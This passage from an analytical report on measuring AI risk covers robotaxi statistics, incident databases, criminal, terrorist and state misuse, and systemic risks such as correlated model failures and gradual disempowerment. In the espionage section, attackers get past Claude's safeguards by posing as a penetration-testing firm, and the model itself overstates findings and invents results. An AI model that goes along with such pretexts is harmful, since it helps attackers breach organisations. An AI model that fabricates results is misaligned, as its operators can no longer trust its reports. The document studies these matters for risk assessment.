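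The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use and that the system stays the same. Driverless cars meet neither condition fully. Companies keep changing the software, and a strict analysis would restart the count with every release. Waymo instead combines the miles from all its releases, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. Waymo notes that recent miles make up most of the total, which helps, but a fault introduced by last month's update would barely change an average over several years.

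### The California freeway ban

The conditions of use can also change, as they did when Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo stopped using freeways and filed a voluntary recall covering the software in 3,871 cars, which were to avoid highways until they received an update.

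The service later resumed. On 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November.

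California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, and the department said that they had kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the Route 101 site. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

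In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) discussed the ban alongside the company's crash record. The two are compatible because the 82% figure covers only surface streets, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The figure also counts injuries, so a car that drives into a closed road and hits nobody adds miles to the record but no injuries. The department acted because a road crew could have been hurt, and crash statistics don't include near misses.

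An average can also hide a serious weakness within the conditions it covers. Suppose that one mile in every 100,000 runs through an unusual road layout, where a driverless car is a hundred times as likely as a human driver to injure someone. Given the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, this would add only about 0.004 to Waymo's overall rate of 0.67, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. But for people who work in such a place, the car would be far more dangerous than the drivers it replaced.

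The three cars on Route 101 illustrate another problem with the statistics, which is that miles driven by the same fleet are not fully independent trials. Driverless cars in a fleet run similar software, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Three human drivers who enter the same closure have each made their own error, although one may have followed another. A hundred driverless cars passing safely through similar roadworks may therefore be little more evidence of safety than one car doing so. Shared software also allows a single correction to reach the whole fleet, but the spring recall did not end the trouble on freeways.

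### What incident databases count

Most AI products have no measure of use comparable to Waymo's mileage, so researchers rely on collections of reported incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public archive. People submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors group all reports of the same event into a single incident. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

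The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. Its software searches the world's news for stories about harm from AI and groups the articles by event. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. A robotaxi that drives onto a closed road without hitting anyone would be a hazard.

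Both collections include misuse as well as accidents, so neither total measures how often AI systems make mistakes. A voice-cloning fraud and a chatbot's invented legal case may each count as one incident, although they have different causes and do very different amounts of damage.

Incident totals can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how much AI is used. If incidents rose by 56% in a year, the number per use would have fallen by 22% if use had doubled, but risen by about 25% if use had grown by only a quarter. Reliable figures for use are hard to find because companies choose what to publish. Even a count of weekly users would not be enough, since one person may ask for a recipe while another leaves an agent running all night.

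Reporting is also uneven. Journalists are more likely to write about the first lawyer to cite a case that an AI made up than about later ones, so coverage of a type of mistake can decline even as the mistake becomes more common. Databases also miss errors that no one notices, and they are likely to miss events in countries with few reporters or in languages they cover poorly.

These problems remain even where the law requires companies to report crashes, as in the United States. IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicates from the federal records, along with incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes on public roads, of which they judged only 22% serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Until new rules took effect in 2025, a company had to report a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Raising the reporting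 threshold can reduce the number of reports without making the cars any safer.

After this cleaning, the researchers had 89 reportable crashes involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise (a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed), and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. Only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so the institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Zoox's count might be low because its cars drove carefully or because they drove very little.

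An incident database is more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does. A hospital that plans to buy an AI system for writing up patients' notes can search the database for failures of similar products and test for each one before signing a contract. One well-documented case is enough to justify such a test, even if nobody knows how common the failure is.

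## Misuse of current systems by criminals, terrorists and states

An accident can happen when a system handles a situation badly, but misuse also requires someone who wants to cause harm, tries to and succeeds. Analysts therefore estimate the risk of misuse by splitting it into factors and working out how AI changes each one.

### The factors behind misuse

The expected yearly harm from one kind of misuse is the number of people who want to cause the harm (N), multiplied by the share of them who try (s), the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and the damage from each success (D).

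expected harm = N × s × p × D

Suppose 1,000 people want to sabotage factories in some country, one in 100 of them tries each year, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. That gives ten attempts and 0.1 expected successes a year, or about one success a decade. If an AI system triples the chance that an attempt succeeds, expected successes rise to 0.3 a year, or about three a decade. If each success does £2 million of damage, the expected harm rises from £200,000 to £600,000 a year.

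Uplift is the change that AI makes to these factors, compared with the other means people have. Researchers often use the word more narrowly, for the change in the chance of success alone. The comparison with other means can change the estimate a lot. If the original 0.1 describes attackers with no help, and a search engine would double it to 0.2 without AI, then AI adds only 0.1 successes a year, half of what it first seemed to add.

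AI can also change several factors at once, and defenders can use it too.

| Invented case | Share who try | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| AI triples the chance of success | 1% | 3% | 0.3 |
| AI also doubles the share who try | 2% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Defenders then stop half the attacks that would have succeeded | 2% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

The 0.6 is probably too high, because people who try only because AI makes the attack look easy may be less capable than those who would have tried anyway.

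*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a hypothetical case in which novices try to make a dangerous pathogen. It defines uplift as the expected yearly harm with an AI assistant minus the expected yearly harm without one. In its model, the chance of success depends on how long a person works at an attempt, so safeguards that slow people down without stopping them can still reduce the estimated harm. But the model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so it leaves out any additional attempts that AI encourages.

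*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated each factor in the risk for nine cyberattack scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the total risk. AI added to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, so no single factor explained the increase. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions while the methods are so new, so their work is better evidence of which factors to watch than of the size of the risk.

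### Fraud, impersonation and sexual imagery

A fraudster can fail thousands of times and still make a living, so the number of attempts matters more than the chance that any one succeeds. AI makes each attempt cheaper. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI describes scammers using AI to create social media profiles, identity documents, cloned voices and videos of public figures or relatives.

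The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. Americans filed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of about $893 million. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the center received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. Complaints that referred to AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

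The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,000 in the rest, but this gap may come from the kind of fraud rather than the use of AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams, which tend to take unusually large sums from each victim. Those scams made up about 71% of AI-linked losses but only 41% of all losses.

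The way the FBI counts these cases is a larger problem. In a reply quoted by Shadow AI Watch, the bureau told The Register, a technology news site, that it identifies them from complainants' statements and the keywords they use, and that the true number could be higher. A woman who wires money after hearing a convincing copy of her son's voice may never learn that it was a copy, in which case her complaint won't mention AI. The method could also count too many cases. Someone who lost money to a scheme promising profits from an "AI trading program" might mention AI even if the program never existed and the fraudsters wrote every message themselves.

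People are poor at spotting AI-generated fakes. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%. A fraudster using a cloned voice must also reach the victim, invent a believable emergency and get the money out, so the 80% figure does not measure how often the fraud succeeds.

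AI contributes to the abuse of sexual imagery mainly by increasing the share of people who try to make fake images. Many of the tools are free or cheap, need no technical skill and let users stay anonymous. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make and share sexual pictures of classmates, mostly girls, and few of those pupils could have produced a realistic fake by hand.

The best-known figures on sexual imagery measure different things. An estimated 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, but this doesn't show how many victims there are. In the UK, 15% of adults report having seen deepfake pornographic images, though many of them could have seen the same widely shared image. The figure closest to a victim count comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. This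 misses people who don't know that such images exist. Bengio and colleagues found little expert agreement on how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how much AI-generated child sexual abuse material circulates in schools.

Detection also does less to prevent harm from fake nudes than from fraud. A bank customer who recognises a fake voice keeps their money, but a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake.

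AI can also do skilled work for criminals who break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. AI agents did nearly all of the work in a theft of login tokens from more than 40 companies, which took about 34 hours.

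Anthropic concludes that AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed teams and individuals. It bases this judgment on cases it selected as notable, which it says aren't typical. The cyberattack models, however, show no consistent tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Both may be right, since a few individuals could now manage what once took a team while skilled groups gain just as much in other ways.

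### What terrorists have done with AI

There are far fewer terrorists than fraudsters, and most terrorists use simple weapons. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in the EU in 2025. Terrorists completed 22 of them, killing six people. Stabbing was the most common method. A knife attack needs no technical advice, so a chatbot would do little to make one more likely to succeed.

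Europol found that terrorists and violent extremists used AI mostly for propaganda, including deepfakes and memes. They also used chatbots to attract recruits, and AI applications for preliminary research before attacks. Much of the propaganda was hateful but legal, partly because most tools refuse illegal requests. Some users, however, shared ways to get around the refusals.

Translation may be the most useful of these services to a group with supporters in several countries. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, notes that such groups once needed translators, printing presses and secret distribution networks. It predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Terrorist groups tend to prefer proven methods because a failed experiment can expose the whole network. Propaganda that is easier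 to produce must also still compete for attention, and most people who see extremist material reject it.

Police and prosecutors have documented a few cases in which an attacker asked an AI system for help with planning. According to My Privacy Blog, Las Vegas police said that Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in January 2025, had used ChatGPT and other generative AI in planning the attack. The same site cites federal court documents, which say that records from an AI chat application show Guy Bartkus researched explosives before a bombing later that year that killed one person and injured four. According to CSIS, an Indian charge sheet from May 2026 alleges that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about making an explosive device from YouTube and ChatGPT.

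These records show that the men used AI, or in the Delhi case that investigators believe the suspect did, but not that any of the attacks would have failed without it. Livelsberger was a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces and may already have known much of what he asked about. The Delhi suspect allegedly had videos as well as a chatbot. A court can convict a bomber without deciding which source taught him more, so criminal cases seldom provide the comparison needed to estimate uplift.

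Interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, offer stronger evidence of organised use. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted them over 57 sessions. Both main factions had used AI for help with weapons, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission reviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich and one former fighter say that the factions had set up dedicated AI units and that foreign trainers taught senior members using a projector.

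Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) calls this one of the first in-depth field studies of how an active terrorist organisation adopted the most capable AI systems. The study contradicts the view that jihadists use AI only for propaganda, but it is weaker evidence of how much AI helped them. The former members described their own experience from memory, and the groups could also learn from the internet and experienced fighters. Nobody could compare their attacks with those of a similar group that had no chatbots. ADF Magazine, a military magazine on African security, adds that the interviewees were last active in 2024, so they described systems much weaker than today's.

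Attack totals don't settle the matter either. The number of attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025 while AI use was spreading, but completed jihadist attacks rose from six to nine. Changes this small could have many causes. Of the 23 uncompleted attacks in 2025, Europol records 20 as foiled and three as failed. Better technical advice might have helped some of the three succeed, though some of the foiled plots might also have failed without intervention. CSIS blames many failures on stress, inexperience and poor logistics, which a chatbot can't remove. It expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, which is a reasonable reading of the cases so far.

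### The November 2025 espionage campaign

State intelligence services already employ people who can break into computer networks, but they don't have enough of these people's time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known account of how AI can help such people do more in the time they have.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The attackers used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, through its programming agent, Claude Code. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. They targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

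Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Human operators assigned the tasks and stepped in only for a few important decisions. Copies of the agent searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected login details, and sorted and extracted data. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* (Piscitello) quotes Anthropic's claim that this was the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to "confirmed high-value targets" for intelligence collection.

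The model also made errors that are common in office use. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside experts doubted the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers, and thought existing defences would probably catch the tools involved. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, since it sells AI for cyber defence and its account made the model look powerful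 and well guarded. But the company also admitted that criminals had misused its product and described the product's failures, which is unlikely to help sell it.

The 80–90% figure is the model's share of the effort and doesn't measure how important that effort was. People still chose the targets and decided how far to go. But if skilled staff are the scarce resource, a team that does only 20% of the work itself can run five times as many operations with the same people, and one that does 10% can run ten times as many. Checking the model's work for errors reduces the gain. If checking takes another 10% of the original effort, the second team can run only five times as many operations. These estimates assume that the team has enough worthwhile targets and that each operation is as likely to succeed as before.

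A later case in Anthropic's 2026 account shows the gain in speed more clearly. A group whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Spies usually have to stop and rebuild their tools once defenders learn to recognise the tools. This group used AI agents to watch for detection and alter the malware until security products no longer flagged it. Human operators mainly adjusted the automated workflows. Anthropic says capable attackers could now, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

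AI gives states a similar advantage in propaganda. Bengio and colleagues describe an 8,221-person experiment that compared AI-written propaganda with real covert propaganda. The AI text raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points and the real propaganda by 23. A government with professional propagandists would therefore gain little persuasiveness but could produce far more text for the same money. Getting people to read the text often costs more than writing it. AI companies that investigated such campaigns found little sign that people shared the material widely.

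States may not keep their lead in these methods for long. Anthropic found that the method it described in November 2025 had spread within months to criminals and lone individuals, helped by free software that automates many of the same steps.

### Detected misuse and the missing comparison

An AI company can count the accounts it bans, police can count arrests, and victims can report their losses, but all these figures depend on how hard people look for misuse. If a company bans 1,000 accounts for fraud in one year and 2,000 in the next, fraud on its service may have doubled. It may also have stayed the same, at 10,000 fraudulent accounts, while better monitoring raised the share the company catches from 10% to 20%.

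The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic responded to the 2025 campaign by banning the accounts involved, notifying the affected organisations and adding new detection tools. No company can take these steps for a downloaded open-weight model, so detected misuse could fall because attackers have given up or because they have switched to a model nobody monitors.

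Even a complete list of AI-assisted crimes would not show how much AI had helped the people who committed them (the uplift), because that also requires an estimate of what they would have done without it. Some fraudsters would have used a call centre, and some spies would have hacked fewer companies by hand. Trends in attacks don't provide that estimate either. Bengio and colleagues quote a figure that attacks using stolen or faked identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, but they consider it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks.

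To test how much AI helps criminals, researchers can compare volunteers with and without AI on harmless versions of a task, since they can't randomly assign chatbots to real criminals. However, volunteers don't have to evade police and have less reason to persist. Investigators could improve the evidence from real cases by recording every source of help an offender used, as Indian investigators did when they listed YouTube alongside ChatGPT.

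## Systemic risks: harm without a single culprit

After an accident or a crime, an investigator can look for the system that failed or the person who misused it, but systemic harm may have no such culprit. ("Systemic" does not have its EU meaning here.) Such harm can arise when people overload a shared institution, when many firms depend on the same technology, when AI replaces human work and skill, or when competitors rush because their rivals do.

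### Overload at arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen what comes in. In September 2016 arXiv received 9,869 submissions, and in September 2024 it received 20,569, so the number took about eight years to double. It nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's own blog. Those 40,363 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

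Boboris blames the loss of a natural limit on submissions. Writing a paper used to take so long that moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than everyone else. AI tools now make parts of research faster. A physicist who finishes three sound papers in the time that one used to take has done nothing wrong. If she held two of them back, arXiv would still have 40,361 submissions to moderate. But if submissions double while volunteer moderators work the same number of hours, each paper gets half as much of their time.

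On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris called a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month.

One month is too short to judge the cap. October has an extra day, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360, whereas monthly totals had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth a little, or the difference may be chance. Authors can also get round the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns. Ten co-authors could post 20 papers a month between them.

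Avasthi (2026) objects that, by capping submissions, arXiv now ties how much science enters the record to volunteers' free time rather than to how much research people do. A careful researcher with three good papers faces the same cap as someone posting three poor ones, and even rejected papers count towards it. But without any limit, the moderators would still run out of time, and everyone's papers would wait longer or get less scrutiny.

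It is unclear how much of the growth in arXiv submissions AI caused. While telescoper attributes most of it to AI, Boboris says only that AI tools are helping to drive it. Submissions have been rising since arXiv opened in 1991. Avasthi notes that submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, but some of that increase probably comes from more people studying AI rather than using it to write papers.

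### Shared failure

When several systems fail together because they share a component or flaw, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose ten banks each use an AI system to approve payments, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If all ten banks rent the same model and every failure comes from that model, they fail together on 1% of days.

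Most real arrangements lie somewhere between these extremes. Let p be the chance that one system fails on a given day, n the number of systems, and c the share of each system's failures that come from a common cause. Then, approximately,

chance that all fail = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)^n

If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The second is 0.009 to the power of ten, which is negligible. All ten banks therefore fail together on about 0.1% of days.

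| Ten banks, each failing on 1% of days | Chance that all fail on a given day | Roughly how often | Failures per bank per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 1 in 10^20 | Practically never | 3.65 |
| A tenth of failures shared | 0.1% | Once in 2.7 years | 3.65 |
| One shared model | 1% | 3.65 times a year | 3.65 |

The last column is the same in every row, so a supervisor who inspects the banks one at a time can't tell the three arrangements apart. Adding more banks hardly helps, because the first term doesn't depend on n. The difference matters to customers, who can use another card if one bank's payments stop but may be unable to buy food if every bank's do.

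Language models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers doesn't make failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies and designs. If that pattern continues, common-cause failures could make up a larger share of errors as models improve, although the total number of errors would fall.

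Agreement between pairs can also understate how often every system fails at once. Suppose three models each fail on 20 days out of 1,000, and each pair fails together on five of them. All three fail together on five days if those days are the same for every pair, but never if each pair's days are different. A regulator who measured only pairs would get identical figures in both cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the overlap directly across 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%, with a plausible range of 3.0% to 8.1%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%. A company that took a vote among all 67 models would still have got those 17 problems wrong. The count is small, and some of the problems may have been very hard or had a faulty answer key. The result is therefore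 better evidence that pairwise correlations can underestimate shared errors than of how often AI systems will fail together at work.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines programming competitions and finds that AI assistants seem to have made coding style more uniform, while overall approaches to problems stayed diverse. In competitions where the entries were more alike, scores fell further when the organisers moved from the public leaderboard to the private one. Uniformity may therefore do no harm until something unexpected exposes a shared weakness.

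Researchers have argued about shared algorithms most in the context of hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure how many the models treated unfairly.

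Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm need not leave more people jobless. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Once the first firm has hired its top choice, the second may hire the runner-up. A single algorithm may also make bias easier to find and correct. They accept that firms lose information when they all rely on one judgement, and that a shared algorithm may favour familiar kinds of candidate over unfamiliar ones who might do well.

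The argument about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, so it offers little reassurance about banks. The number of payment failures is not fixed, so a shared system that stops payments at ten banks can raise the total.

### What financial regulators found

Financial regulators have tried to measure dependence on shared AI systems. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Financial firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in their critical functions.

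By November 2026 the concern had grown. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI was making cyber and operational risks more prominent and tying the financial system together through common technologies and providers. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had urged financial firms in a published letter (FSB, 2026) to make sure that their critical outside suppliers could withstand disruption.

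A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, suggests why suppliers matter. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, reports that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the firms' reported relationships for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. About 100 firms completed the full survey, and their answers were self-reported.

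An international survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, found similar concentration. In it, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's, so at least 33% used both. Having two suppliers protects a firm if one has an outage, but offers less protection against errors that both suppliers' models make.

AI agents could cause harm even if each one works as intended. If a million savers had agents that moved their money whenever a bank looked weak, each agent would protect its owner, but together they could drain the bank before its managers or regulators had time to respond. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank of England's concern that agents reacting to similar information could amplify market stress in this way. The central bank is using simulated markets to study agents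 that manage investments.

Most firms have not yet given agents that much freedom. Business Quarter reports that 80% of respondents to the British survey used agents to support human decisions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. An AI-driven run on a bank is therefore still mostly a forecast, but firms already depend on a few suppliers.

### Displacement and dependence

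AI that works well may also do harm if it takes over work through which people earn a living or learn a trade. Studies from three countries differ on what has happened to young workers.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring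 in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The American and French results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people loses 50 staff a year and used to replace them all with graduates. If it now hires 25 graduates and 25 experienced workers, its headcount stays the same while its graduate hiring halves. Both results could describe firms like this one.

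The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the others, because it suggests that something other than AI reduced youth hiring. Interest rates rose in many countries around the time chatbots became popular, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Measures of exposure usually describe what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer uses it. Together, the three studies make it plausible that AI has harmed some young workers, but they don't support the claim that it has already caused mass unemployment.

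Fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer experts later, since most experts began as juniors. People who keep their jobs may also lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

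That fall is worrying because these doctors would have to manage alone if the AI failed. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the later period, so tiredness may explain part of the fall.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence about learning, from a randomised experiment in which some of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with an AI assistant. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Another group had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They improved even more in practice and did about as well in the exam as pupils who had never had AI. The design of an AI assistant therefore seems to partly determine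 how dependent pupils become on it.

People may also stop using their own judgement while the AI is still available. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, which took more effort, they accepted more wrong suggestions. An employer who asks staff to check AI output but allows no time for corrections may get very little checking.

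### Competition that rewards haste

A company that would prefer to test its AI system longer may fear that a rival will release first. Suppose two firms share a market worth £100 million. If both test thoroughly or both rush, they split the market equally, but if only one rushes, it takes £80 million. Rushing also costs a firm an average of £15 million in accidents. One firm's profit, in millions of pounds, then depends on both decisions:

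| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | 20 |
| Firm rushes | 65 | 35 |

Each firm earns £15 million more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and earn £35 million each, although they would earn £50 million each if both tested. A more careful manager at one firm would only lose sales. A £20 million fine for rushing would change the result, because each firm would then earn more by testing, whatever its rival did.

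Some companies have openly allowed for this pressure. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The policy shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its choices, but it isn't evidence that competition has made any particular product less safe.

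Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that military competition is harder to control than commercial competition because governments can fine companies, but no world government can fine a state for rushing a weapon into service. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Each side could understand that such weapons might cause accidents and still deploy them for fear of losing to a faster opponent.

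Competitors sometimes show restraint. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In finance today, according to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own, even though each would presumably profit from a faster system that worked. However, a firm that trades badly loses its own money, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI product may fall on people other than its developer.

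### Gradual disempowerment and accumulating risk

More capable systems could strengthen all of these effects. An agent that can write a whole paper may burden moderators more than a tool that polishes sentences, and employers have more reason to replace workers with a system that rarely needs help. Some researchers think these changes could eventually add up to a catastrophe without any dramatic failure.

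*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tried to seize power. On its account, institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, each replacement may be sensible, but institutions will have less reason to look after the people they no longer need.

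Changes in one area could then speed up changes in another. Suppose a government comes to get most of its revenue from taxing AI companies rather than wages. It then has less reason to respond to unhappy workers, and restricting AI would put more of its revenue at risk. The companies can use their wealth to lobby for rules that favour further automation, and people who no longer have jobs can't strike.

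In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms from AI could accumulate and weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. For example, fraud might leave people unwilling to trust official messages, while unemployment reduces tax revenue and hospitals come to depend on one supplier. A cyberattack on the power grid could then do far more damage than it would have ten years earlier. Most discussions of AI catastrophe focus instead on a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking over.

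Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can cheaply make AI systems do what their users want, because people could then ask their own AI advisers what was happening and how to protect their interests. This argument is persuasive for people who still have enough money or votes to act on the advice, but less so for people who have no leverage left. Greenblatt worries more that a small group of people would use AI to take power.

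Another reply is that slow changes leave time to respond. Shah and colleagues make this point about structural risks in general in Google DeepMind's safety plan. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect organisations to adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve. Societies have corrected some slow harms, such as damage to the ozone layer, but doing so took agreement on the cause and governments willing to act. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would gradually lose the power to make their governments act, in which case extra time would help less.

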